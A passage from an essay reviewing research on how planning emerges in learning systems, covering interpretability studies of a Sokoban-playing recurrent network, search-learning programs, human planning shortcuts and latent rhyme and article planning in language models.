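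This kind of agent also plans during the early stage, because its actor learns from imagined experience generated by the world model, which is background planning. The delay turns off only planning at the moment of decision. Tran and Yu justify the delay by the need for a decent model. They don't claim that the planner needs a stock of reinforced responses.

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026), in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, begin with search. Their program receives a full description of each puzzle, including what every action does and what counts as the goal. What it lacks at first is any useful estimate of how far away the goal is. It keeps a list of unfinished plans and always extends the one with the highest score:

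$$f(s,a) = g(s) + w\,Q_\theta(s,a)$$

Each step counts as −1, so $g(s)$ is minus the number of steps taken so far. $Q_\theta(s,a)$ is a network's estimate of the total for the remaining steps, and $w$ is 2. A plan with three steps taken and an estimated five to go scores −3 + 2(−5) = −13. A plan with six steps taken and an estimated two to go scores −6 + 2(−2) = −10. The program extends the second plan because its score is higher.

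When a search reaches the goal, the program counts how many steps remained at each point on the path and trains the network on those counts. It also learns a fixed penalty for actions that led to a dead end. Better estimates shorten the next search, which lets the program solve harder puzzles.

The results are good evidence that planning can produce heuristics. After training on puzzles with at most 29 blocks, the network could solve block-stacking puzzles with up to 488 blocks without search, by always taking the action it rated highest. It solved 681 of 1,000 Sokoban puzzles this way. With search, it solved all 1,000 and examined about 207 options per puzzle. An earlier program that used the same kind of search with a different learned estimate examined about 3,300.

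Search didn't always help after training. On the largest block-stacking puzzles, the network alone solved every test, but adding search reduced the success rate to 79%. Aichmüller and colleagues explain that these puzzles have a huge number of possible actions, and that the network is better at ranking the actions available in one situation than at comparing situations far apart.

An uninformed planner can teach itself to judge, but only if its first searches sometimes reach the goal. In the 24-puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles around a five-by-five grid, the program found no solutions during training, so it had nothing to learn from and solved none of the tests. Earlier programs solved them all, partly because they searched for longer after each failure.

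Aichmüller and colleagues don't test the order either, because although they remove parts of their training method one at a time, they never compare search from the start with search after a period of ordinary reinforcement learning. They do show that a learner can begin with search and get its heuristics afterwards. On the same Sokoban puzzles, a program that learned by taking one step at a time solved 309 without search, fewer than half as many as theirs. But the two programs differed in other ways, so the order of learning may not explain the gap.

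### How people shorten the search

People can't examine thousands of positions a second, so they have to leave out even more. Daniel, Schuck and Niv's *How to divide and conquer the world, one step at a time* discusses an experiment in which Huys and colleagues (2015) asked people to plan three to five moves around a network of six places. Most moves won or lost a little, but three lost 70 points and one won 140.

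The players used three shortcuts. They pruned, largely ignoring whatever lay beyond a big loss. They broke long journeys into fragments, which often ended with the move that won 140 points. They also reused fragments they had worked out before, and which ones each player reused depended on their early experience of the task.

The players lost very few points by taking these shortcuts. On one five-move problem, the best route began with a heavy loss but passed through the 140-point move twice, for a total of 70 points. Most players chose the second-best route, worth 60. A player who prunes at the first big loss never sees the later gains that make up for it.

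Players first found a fragment by planning, though reusing it looks like a habit. They may have learned pruning from past losses, or turning away from bad prospects may be an inborn reaction, like the nausea in Byrnes's example of the cake. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because every player was an adult with a lifetime of rewards and losses.

Other models of human planning rely more directly on reinforcement. In a scheme called plan-until-habit, which Kuperwajs and colleagues review, people look a few steps ahead and then use stored values from past experience to evaluate the situation they would reach. This would explain why people plan less deeply under time pressure and gradually shift towards habit as they practise. Reinforced values here serve the same function as AlphaZero's value network.

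People's judgement and search also seem to improve together. In a game where players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board, experts plan further ahead than novices and overlook fewer features of the position. Researchers still dispute how much of an expert's advantage in chess comes from deeper search and how much from recognising patterns. This evidence does not show which ability develops first.

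### Where the judgement can come from

Every planner needs a way to rank the futures it imagines, but some planners don't have to learn one. Aichmüller and colleagues compare their trained network with LAMA, a planner that works out its guidance from each problem's description without any training. Both solved all 1,000 Sokoban puzzles, though LAMA examined about 15 times as many options. LAMA also solved every test problem in a satellite-scheduling set, while the trained network solved 61%. When someone supplies accurate rules and a goal, a planner can choose well from the beginning. So the logical claim fails for agents with built-in planners, unless its defenders count the learning done by the people who wrote those planners.

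The practical claim is stronger, because in long tasks a planner without good evaluations runs out of time, and a learned estimate can save a great deal of computation. But programmers can write the estimates themselves, as they did for Deep Blue, or the planner can calculate them from the results of its own searches. The estimates therefore don't have to come from an earlier stage of reinforced behaviour. Reward is essential to learning them in AlphaZero and MuZero, but these programs are already searching while they learn.

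Animals are in a different position because nobody gives them the rules or states their goals. A baby who wants juice can still recognise success by the taste, and the juice is only a few movements away. If her predictions were good enough, she could find such a short plan without having learned which intermediate positions are promising. She would need learned evaluations more for plans that take hours or days. She may also have to develop the ability to search, which all of these programs had from the start. The same is true of a network that has to learn to plan through training.

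## What reward-trained networks learn first when no planner is built in

Programmers wrote the search procedure for AlphaZero and MuZero, and training taught the networks to judge moves and positions. To plan, a network without a built-in planner would have to learn both searching and judging from reward. The best evidence that this is possible comes from a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind designed this kind of network in 2019. Bush and colleagues trained one with no built-in world model or search procedure and no expert games to imitate, and examined it at many points during training.

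### A puzzle with permanent mistakes

A Sokoban player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. If the corner isn't a target, the puzzle may now be impossible.

The network gets 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off, and gets another 10 for finishing. It also loses 0.01 points per step, and an attempt ends after about 120 steps. Because each box is rewarded separately, a network with no foresight can score points by pushing whichever box is next to a target. If reward does tend to build simple responses first, it can easily do so in this game.

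The network's memory has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers by combining them with those of the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run in sequence three times before each move, and the network carries its memory over to the next move. The design does not specify what the numbers should represent.

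Bush and colleagues used a model-free method to train the network for 250 million steps on 900,000 puzzles. It then solved 97.3% of puzzles it had never seen. They also built 200 puzzles in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The trained network solved none of these when it could move immediately, but it solved most of them when it had to stand still for a few steps first.

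### Reading the plan and changing it

To find out what the network was doing with the extra time, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes could also predict "never" for either event. Each probe's only input was the 32 numbers that one layer held for that square.

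The researchers scored the probes on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. According to *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, Bush's own summary of the study, the probes scored above 0.8 for the player's steps and above 0.86 for pushes. Probes given only the contents of the square scored about 0.2 and 0.25. The network's memory therefore holds a good deal of information about its future moves.

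The answers for all the squares form a map of arrows. At the start of a puzzle, short chains of arrows appear beside the boxes and grow towards the targets. Other chains start at the targets and grow back towards the boxes until the chains meet. The network extends several of these routes at once. In one puzzle, its first route sent a box down into a corridor, where the box would have blocked the player from reaching another box and target. Over the next few rounds of computation, the network replaced this route with a longer one. In other puzzles, it first directed two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them.

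Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 in which one box can be pushed to a target by a short or a long route. Without these edits, the network takes the short route. They added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and the pattern for a direction to the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

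| Edit to the final layer | Patterns from trained probes | Random patterns of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the longer path | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the longer route | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Similar edits let the network solve corridor puzzles without waiting. These results are strong evidence that the plans influence behaviour, which is the third condition in the test of planning.

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes a partial check on the study. Teams of AI agents received the trained network and the research question, but not the findings. On average, the teams recovered 8.33 of the 11 findings, but they missed the search from both ends. The check isn't fully independent, because Chung also worked on the original study and the study may have been in the training data of the agents' language models.

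### What came before the plans?

The dispute over heuristics depends most on what the network could do before it could plan. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million steps of training, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how accurately probes could read its future moves and how much the decoded plan improved when the network was given five steps to wait. They also counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty puzzles each copy could solve only with the waiting time.

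The three measures rose together. Copies with clearer plans gained more from waiting, and so did copies that improved their plans more while they waited. Both the plans and the ability to refine them appeared well within the first fifth of training, and the plans became slightly more accurate after that.

This is a correlation across copies of one network. It neither shows nor rules out a distinct stage in which the network relied on heuristics and had no plans. The comparison counts only the extra puzzles that each copy solved by waiting, so it doesn't show how many the network could already solve before it could refine a plan. The first copy also comes late for detecting such a stage. An attempt lasts at most 120 steps, so the network had made more than 8,000 attempts by then, and a short heuristic stage could already have ended.

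The measures are also harder to interpret early in training. The probes predict what each copy will do later in the same puzzle. If an early copy wanders, its later moves are hard to predict for that reason alone, so low accuracy doesn't prove that it has no plans. An early copy might also refine plans for easy puzzles without solving any additional medium ones. To look for a heuristic stage, researchers would need copies from the first million steps and a count of the easy puzzles each could solve with its plans disabled.

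Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own network of the same design and followed it for longer. They compared how well it did with eight waiting steps and with none. The benefit of waiting appeared within the first 70 million steps of training, then kept growing on hard puzzles but shrank on medium ones.

The figures fit at least two explanations for the decline on medium puzzles. The network may have learned to plan fast enough that it no longer needed the extra time, or it may have learned direct responses to common situations. In the second case, planning would have come before some of its heuristics.

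The network also sometimes walked in a circle before a push that it couldn't undo, and its decoded plans changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Taufeeque and colleagues then trained a version that could stand still for a smaller penalty than walking. It did some of its waiting by standing still, but spent the same total number of steps on detours. In this case, reward seems to have strengthened a behaviour because it gave the network time to plan, which is a more direct influence on planning than building up a stock of if-then responses.

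### How the finished network extends a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the same network's individual weights. Its three layers have 96 channels in total, each holding one number per square. The researchers found that 59 of these channels carry the plan. Many correspond to a single direction, so a high number for a square in a "box moves right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

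Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

The network builds a route in the following way:

1. Weights that respond to boxes and targets start short pieces of route beside them.
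2. Other weights extend each piece by a square at a time. If a box is going to move right from one square, they mark the next square to the right as well. A mirror-image set of weights extends routes backwards from targets. Weaker weights add turns, so the network prefers to continue straight while it can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The extension weights carry these back along the route and erase it, which gives another route a chance to form.
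4. If two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one puzzle, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. At first both routes appeared with similar strength, but within a step or two the slightly stronger one had eliminated the other. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the two directions, both routes remained active.

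With this mechanism, even a very short version of the planner would earn reward, contrary to the argument that a planner's parts are useless until all of them are in place. A network that could extend a route by just one square could already push a box onto the target beside it. Extending routes by two squares would earn a little more, and so on. Reward could therefore lengthen the planner gradually, without first building a separate set of heuristics for it to use.

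The one-square version would be hard to distinguish from a heuristic such as "if a box is next to a target, push it onto the target". On this account, the early network would have a response that grows into a planner, and both sides of the dispute could claim it as an example. But this is a conjecture. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks they had trained separately, but they examined these networks only after training, so the results don't establish the order in which the parts appeared.

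### Are these just elaborate heuristics?

The network's internal plan improves over 15 extra rounds of computation, even though nothing in training directly rewards an accurate one. In his summary, Bush argues that this is evidence against the network having simply memorised which arrows go with which arrangement of boxes and walls, since there would be no particular reason for a stored answer to improve with more computation.

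The network had trained only on puzzles with four boxes, but it also formed sensible plans for puzzles with five or six. It connected boxes to targets even on boards where the player was missing, though in some of these cases it later lost the plan. When the experimenters added a wall across its intended route after the first step, it found a way round. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, it sometimes used the shortcut and sometimes kept to its old route. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the network succeeds.

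Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) tested an even larger change in board size. Their network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls. It solved a 40 by 40 puzzle after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4, which stabilised longer routes. A network that relied on memorised layouts would be very unlikely to do this.

A network plans if its operations together form courses of action, predict their results and compare them. The individual operations can be simple, as they are at some level in every planner, including AlphaZero's search procedure. A sceptic can correctly say that this network's rules are simple and local, and that "If a box will move right from here, mark the next square too" is a learned response to a feature of the situation, but that doesn't rule out planning.

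The network clearly forms routes. It also predicts some consequences, because its extension weights encode where a push will move a box and its negative numbers mark impossible moves. It compares routes more crudely, because the numbers along a route don't fall as the route gets longer, even though each step reduces the reward. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it connects to the target first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

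The researchers had been more doubtful in their 2024 study. They looked for several plans present at once, and for a value attached to each plan, and found neither, so they concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search. But other results in the study suggested some form of evaluation. When they edited a box's direction so that it would get stuck, the network often didn't follow the edit, and when they stopped editing, it usually went back to a better plan. They thought conflicting information on squares they hadn't edited might explain why the network didn't follow some edits.

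The competing routes found in 2025 remove much of the earlier doubt. Taufeeque and colleagues now describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger's term for a trained network that runs its own search. The term seems fair if "search" can include finding workable routes and keeping the strongest one. The network passes the three-part test of planning, though it evaluates routes mostly by whether they can work.

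The network therefore learned to plan without imitating anyone. Schmied could accept this because the game gives quick feedback, but it is a serious problem for the view that all planning comes from imitation.

### How much the design contributes

The network's design suits Sokoban unusually well and makes a planner easy to learn, even though the designers didn't write one into it. Because the network uses the same weights on every square, once it learns to continue a route to the right, it can do so anywhere on the board. Its grid-shaped memory gives it a place to record each part of the route, and running the layers repeatedly builds a long path out of one-square extensions.

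A network that treated each square separately would have to learn the same rule dozens of times. Its memory also wouldn't be matched to the board from the start. It might still learn to plan from reward, but probably only after much more training, and it might rely on heuristics for longer. The order of learning could therefore depend on the architecture as well as the task.

Bush and colleagues tried several other designs. Two used the same total computation per move but arranged it differently, and were trained for 100 million steps. A third was a ResNet, a deep stack of layers with no memory between moves.

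| Design | Unseen puzzles solved | Extra medium puzzles solved after five waiting steps |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, run nine times per move | 84.9% | 0.8% |
| Nine layers, run once per move | 94.2% | 5.3% |

Researchers could use probes to read plans from both networks in the table, and editing the plans changed what the networks did. They also found preliminary evidence of planning in the ResNet. Its predictions of future pushes became clearer over roughly the first ten of its 24 blocks of layers, as if each block were refining the last one's plan. So a network doesn't have to reuse the same layers to plan, at least if it has enough different ones.

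However, all three designs still had a grid of numbers that matched the board, so comparing them shows how much a network depends on recurrence but not how much it depends on the grid. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment.

### Networks without a map of the board

Two other lines of research use recurrent networks without a grid-shaped memory. In the older one, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind studied meta-reinforcement learning, publishing their main results in 2016 and 2018. They used a model-free method to train a network that could adapt from its record of past actions and rewards.

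Wang and colleagues used the two-step task as one of their tests. In this task, choices after a rare move distinguish a planner from a simple model-free learner. After training, they fixed the network's weights and let it play. Its choices followed the planner's pattern, although its training method was model-free.

This showed that the training method doesn't determine how the trained network chooses. But it is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban results, because the network may have learned a fixed rule that reproduces the planner's choices, as a well-practised human player might. The finished network's choices also don't show what it learned first.

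Newer research puts a network in a much larger world. The agents in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) live in a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares, where they have to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. They can see only the area around them. Food grows in scattered patches that run out and slowly recover. When an agent dies, it starts again in a new landscape.

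The agents learned by a standard model-free method, with the one added requirement that they keep track of their position relative to where they started. This requirement improved their performance in the largest landscapes and substantially affected what their memory represented.

In a new landscape, the trained agents first looped out from the starting point and back, each time in a new direction. Later they travelled more directly between patches they had already found, preferring those they had visited recently or that had supplied a lot of food. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode an agent's future position from its internal activity at least 50 to 100 steps in advance, which they interpret as a sign of planning. They also found that the agents needed memory to survive for long, while planning helped but was not essential.

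Being able to predict an agent's position doesn't show that it plans, because an agent with a fixed tendency to return to good patches would also be predictable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't easily separate planning from a heuristic. Their decoding also gives information about the agent's internal activity, but they don't describe the kind of experiment that made the Sokoban case convincing, in which editing a plan changes the agent's route.

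The agent changes from loops to direct travel within a single life, after its training has finished. This change shows how the agent uses its memory as it gets to know a landscape. It may also look like a heuristic stage followed by planning, but it doesn't show whether training began with simpler responses.

### A proof in which search develops in stages

*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more explicit, mathematical account of the order of learning. It studies a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, which starts at the top of a branching tree that it can't see. At each position, the network can go down one of the branches or back up. It is rewarded only for reaching the goal, which is one of the endpoints. The attempt fails if the network makes an illegal move, such as entering a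 branch it has already tried.

Two parts of the network, known as attention heads, use its record of the attempt so far. One identifies the branches already tried from the current position and makes the network less likely to choose them again. The other makes the network more likely to go back up at a dead end and to go down elsewhere.

Suppose each position has three branches. With invented weights, the second head gives every branch 1 point and going up −3 points. The first head has 30 points to subtract, which it divides equally among the branches already tried. The network is most likely to choose the move with the highest score:

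| Branches already tried | Score for an untried branch | Score for a tried branch | Score for going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | −3 |
| One | 1 | −29 | −3 |
| Two | 1 | −14 | −3 |
| Three | – | −9 | −3 |

The network therefore tries each branch in turn and goes back up only after trying the third. Repeating this throughout the tree produces a complete search procedure called depth-first search.

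Yang and colleagues prove that a policy-gradient method can produce this behaviour from the final reward alone, without examples of successful searches. The network first trains on trees with one level, where it learns to retreat from dead ends and avoid repeating itself. It then trains on trees with two levels, where it learns to leave a whole section once everything below it has failed. After that, it can search deeper trees without further training.

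If the goal is more likely to be in some branches than others, rewarding early success more than late success also teaches the network to try the most likely branches first. For example, suppose a one-level tree has two branches and the goal is on the left 70% of the time. Starting on the left takes one move if the goal is there and three if it isn't, an average of 1.6. Starting on the right averages 2.4.

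This is the closest match so far to the claim that heuristics come first. "At a dead end, go up" and "avoid a branch you have tried" are if-then responses. The network learns them from reward on simple problems, then combines them into a procedure that solves harder ones.

However, the order comes from the curriculum. Yang and colleagues presented one-level trees before two-level trees, so the network had to learn the simpler responses first. Starting with shallow trees gives the network enough early reward to learn from. With three branches at each position, a network that picks at random among its four possible moves will go straight to the goal of a one-level tree once in four attempts on average, but only once in 1,024 attempts in a five-level tree. The proof doesn't establish that a network needs this curriculum, or that it would learn in the same order without it.

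The design also helps the network considerably. Yang and colleagues set most of the attention weights to zero, so one head can compare only positions and the other only types of position. Training has to find the right strengths for these comparisons, but it doesn't have to discover which comparisons are useful.

The finished network doesn't plan in the sense used here either. It searches by moving through the tree and detects dead ends by reaching them, without predicting what it will find. This works because it can always back out of a mistake. In Sokoban, the same responses would soon push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck. To plan there, the network would have to search over predicted positions before making a move.

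## Can planning arise from prediction without reward?

Every trained network described so far learned from some kind of reward, so none of them can show whether a learner needs reward to plan. Language models, however, learn to predict the next word of human-written text before any training by reward. Researchers call a model at this stage a base model. If base models plan, prediction can produce planning without reinforced heuristics.

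At first sight, this training gives a model no reason to look ahead. It adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word that came next, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the network gave it after reading the words before it. (Strictly, the network predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Each term scores only the network's prediction of one word, not what the network expects to come after it.

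### Why prediction can favour looking ahead

Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at the AI company Anthropic, gives a simple reason why a model might look ahead anyway. In a comment reproduced in the discussion of Anthropic's 2025 post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, he uses the example of a question about what to call someone who studies the stars. The answer begins with "An", and a model can confidently predict "An" rather than "A" only if it already predicts that "astronomer" will follow.

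Suppose, with invented figures, that "an" is the right article one time in five. A model that ignores the coming noun does best by always giving "an" a probability of 20% and "a" 80%, for an average loss of 0.50 nats per article. A model that anticipates the noun and gives the right article 90% has a loss of only 0.11. Training therefore favours anticipation, but the reduction applies only to the article, and a small network might reduce its total loss more by learning something else.

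Longer-range planning could improve prediction in a similar way. A poet who plans to end a line on "rabbit" chooses earlier words that lead there, so a model that guesses the ending early will predict those words better.

Training on prediction alone may produce only weak planning, because the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. If it fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the word, and "accountant" is then easy to predict. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) suggest in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that this reduces the pressure to plan, and that models trained by reward on their own output may face more pressure.

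### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could do this by writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. The researchers had set out to show that Claude did this.

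The researchers found instead that the model had already identified possible rhymes at the line break, before writing any of the second line. When they suppressed the internal activity that represented "rabbit", the model ended the line much more often with another rhyme, such as "habit". The earlier words in the line changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a line that ended in "green", even though it doesn't rhyme.

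Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note in *What's the Plan?* that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one proprietary model, which outsiders can't check. The evidence also doesn't rule out a role for reward, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finished product, and Olah points out that developers train such models further, with a different objective, after they have learned to predict text.

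### One word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen define latent planning by two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that the model has a representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that suit the later one. For example, a model given "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it would produce "is" next whatever the capital was, so this isn't backward planning.

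A probe that can read a later word from a model's activity is not enough to meet these conditions. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal. In Llama-3 8B, a probe could often predict which animal was coming. But when they replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the stories switched to that animal in every model they tested.

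Their main experiment used five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had Claude 4 Sonnet write descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", then filtered them by hand and rewrote some. They recorded whether each model continued the resulting 458 descriptions with "a" or "an". All the models did well when the answer was "a", the more common article, but the two smallest chose "a" every time. When the answer was "an", the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes chose it, and the largest did so more than 80% of the time.

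The small models could work out what came next, so their failure had another cause. In a parallel test about animals leaving a group, they wrote sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

To find out how the models chose an article, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into features, each ideally standing for one concept. Features for "accountant" were often active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made models less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. Multiplying the features' activity by five made "an" much more likely in cases the models had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features didn't help.

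The effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the "accountant" feature seems to act partly through intermediate features that favour "an". None of these changes made much difference when the right answer was "a". Perhaps a model defaults to "a" and needs the noun only to choose "an".

### To the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, which require a model to look further ahead. They gave the models 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% of them with a perfect rhyme. It usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Features that detect when a line is about to end then directed its attention back to the end of the first line to get the rhyme sound. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Claude.

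The researchers then replaced the features for the original rhyme with features for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Some of the words leading up to the rhyme also changed, but a model steered towards the new rhyme was no more likely to reach it from the altered words than from the original ones.

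The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. Boosting a feature for "night" in a simple story sometimes produced the whole phrase "in the night", and boosting a feature for "dream" led to "had a recurring dream". But even in the largest model, at most 10% of the altered stories contained the chosen word, adapted the words before it and remained coherent.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from a broader test of 23 Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme, they averaged a model's activity over 85 lines that ended in one sound and subtracted the average for lines that ended in another. They then added 1.5 times the difference at a single position near the end of a new first line. After a first line ending in "brick", one model normally wrote that the house stood for years, enduring "every trick". When they steered it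 towards rhymes with "pain", it wrote "sun and rain" instead.

They also tested whether the earlier words in the second line led up to its rhyme. They hid the first line, removed the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill the gap. The words "enduring sun and", for example, suggest "rain" even to a reader who doesn't know a rhyme is due. In every model, the word it filled in had the intended sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. In a separate test with questions, steering a model towards a different answer also changed how often it used "a" or "an" before the answer.

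Differences between the tests may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible, so a model could retrieve the required sound from it regardless of the words in the middle of the second line. Hiding that line makes a small amount of preparation easier to detect. In the examples that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the ordinary and steered lines differ only in their last few words. Both sets of results are compatible with models that plan a closing phrase but seldom a whole line.

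The plan may also be for a sound rather than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer models between "light" and "night", which rhyme, the probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in a 9-billion-parameter model and 50 in a 27-billion-parameter one.

### Information that a model has but doesn't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models store information about an upcoming rhyme. They trained simple probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. For each model, they measured how much better a probe predicted the rhyming word from activity at the line break than from activity at the first word of the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap in accuracy grew steadily from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen and Llama families, the gap was clearly distinguishable from zero only in the largest models.

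Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a line that ended in a different sound. In the largest Gemma-3 model, this changed the rhyme in 63% of attempts at the most effective layer. The same change had little or no effect in any of the other 13 models, including one with 70 billion parameters. Most of those models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui altered the activity at the last word of the first line. Several models therefore had the information at the line break but made no measurable use of it.

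This result also weakens some of the evidence for forward planning. The last word of the first line is already in the model's input. If researchers alter the activity there so that the model treats "brick" as "pain", it will probably produce a different rhyme, even if it doesn't start selecting one until the end of the second line. Better evidence for planning is that the words before the rhyme change to suit it.

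Maar and colleagues tried to separate planning from improvisation more directly. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after someone lost four of seven, and steered it towards the answer "one" before it began generating its answer. The model produced the singular verb "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they supplied "is" instead of steering, it never produced "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But this was one of their most successful prompts, and across all the questions whose answer was three, steering changed the number to one only about 9% of the time.

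### Which results exclude reward?

Only base models can show what prediction does without reward, but most of the detailed evidence comes from other models. Hanna and Ameisen studied the internal features of instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. Ma and Rui don't specify which versions they used, but their largest Qwen model must have been tuned, because its developers haven't released a base version.

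Of the 23 models Maar and colleagues tested, 11 were base models. All 11 showed some preparation for the rhyme, and steering changed their choice of article before an answer. This is good evidence that predicting text can produce latent planning without reward training. The training text may include some writing by reward-trained models, and most of the rest was written by people who have been rewarded throughout their lives, but the base models' own responses were never reinforced.

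Tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and generally scored higher on the planning measures. Reward should not be credited with the whole difference, because instruction tuning usually combines reward with imitation of example answers, and a tuned model may be more likely to treat the prompt as a request for a rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen also compared the two versions, but only by their answers. Base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but tuned models were much better at choosing "is" when one animal was left, even though the base models also got the number right. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the training content explains this, because sentences about professions resemble ordinary text, while arithmetic is a focus of instruction tuning.

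### Does the model compare alternatives?

Latent planning meets part of the three-part test. The model represents something it will write later, and that representation influences what it writes before then. But a single later word is more an endpoint than a course of action, and the test also requires the model to evaluate plans by predicting their consequences.

The closest thing to a comparison of options is in Claude, which identified several possible rhymes before it started the second line of a couplet. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", "habit" took its place, so the model had alternatives. It may have chosen between them by working out the line each would require and picking the better one. It could equally have used a heuristic, choosing whichever word the first line activated most strongly. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could look for couplets in which the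 most strongly activated rhyme allows no sensible second line. A model that compares consequences should drop that word before it starts writing the line.

A base model also lacks an obvious basis for preferring one outcome to another. Prediction can teach it what tends to follow from what, which $T$ represents in the model-based equation. Ma and Rui cite work in which transformers trained on the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board that researchers could edit. But the equation also needs $R$, the value of each outcome. A base model writes towards a rhyme because poets usually want one, so its apparent preference comes from the people it is predicting. Imitation could in principle also teach it the practice of comparing options, as Schmied's view implies, but these studies don't test for that.

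The models also don't seem to have a general planner for every task. Hanna and Ameisen found separate mechanisms for articles and couplets, and Maar and colleagues found that different parts of a network handled rhymes and answers. In Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender, the Qwen models had few planning features and often got "la" wrong. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan case by case, starting where it reduces their errors most.

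### Simple regularities first?

Because this learning is piecemeal, simpler responses could come first. "After 'is', say 'a'" is a heuristic because it ignores what will follow. The smallest Qwen models never got beyond it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce their prediction error.

If so, heuristics would still come before planning, as Pope and Turner describe, but reward wouldn't have built the heuristics. That would be consistent with the claim that planning needs earlier, simpler responses, but would count against the stronger claim that those responses must come from reinforcement.

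Comparing model sizes gives only indirect evidence about whether heuristics come before planning. A fully trained small model isn't the same as a large model early in training, and a large one might begin to use the upcoming noun almost as soon as it learns which article is more common. Researchers could check by saving copies of one base model throughout training and repeating the "accountant" experiment on each. If heuristics come first, the early copies should choose "a" regardless of the noun, and boosting the "accountant" features should produce "an" only in later copies.

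## Does reward teach language models to check and choose strategies?

Base models can prepare for a word they will write later, but researchers have found little sign that they compare alternatives first. Many newer language models compare alternatives in the text they produce. They write out an approach, detect that it is failing and try another. This is self-evaluation, in which an agent judges its own plan, strategy or answer to decide whether to keep, revise or drop it. A language model can do much of this in words that researchers can read, whereas the Sokoban network revises its routes in its internal activity.

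Language models can clearly check their work and choose strategies. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. A model could hardly finish such long tasks without noticing and repairing its own mistakes, but researchers still disagree about where models learn to do this.

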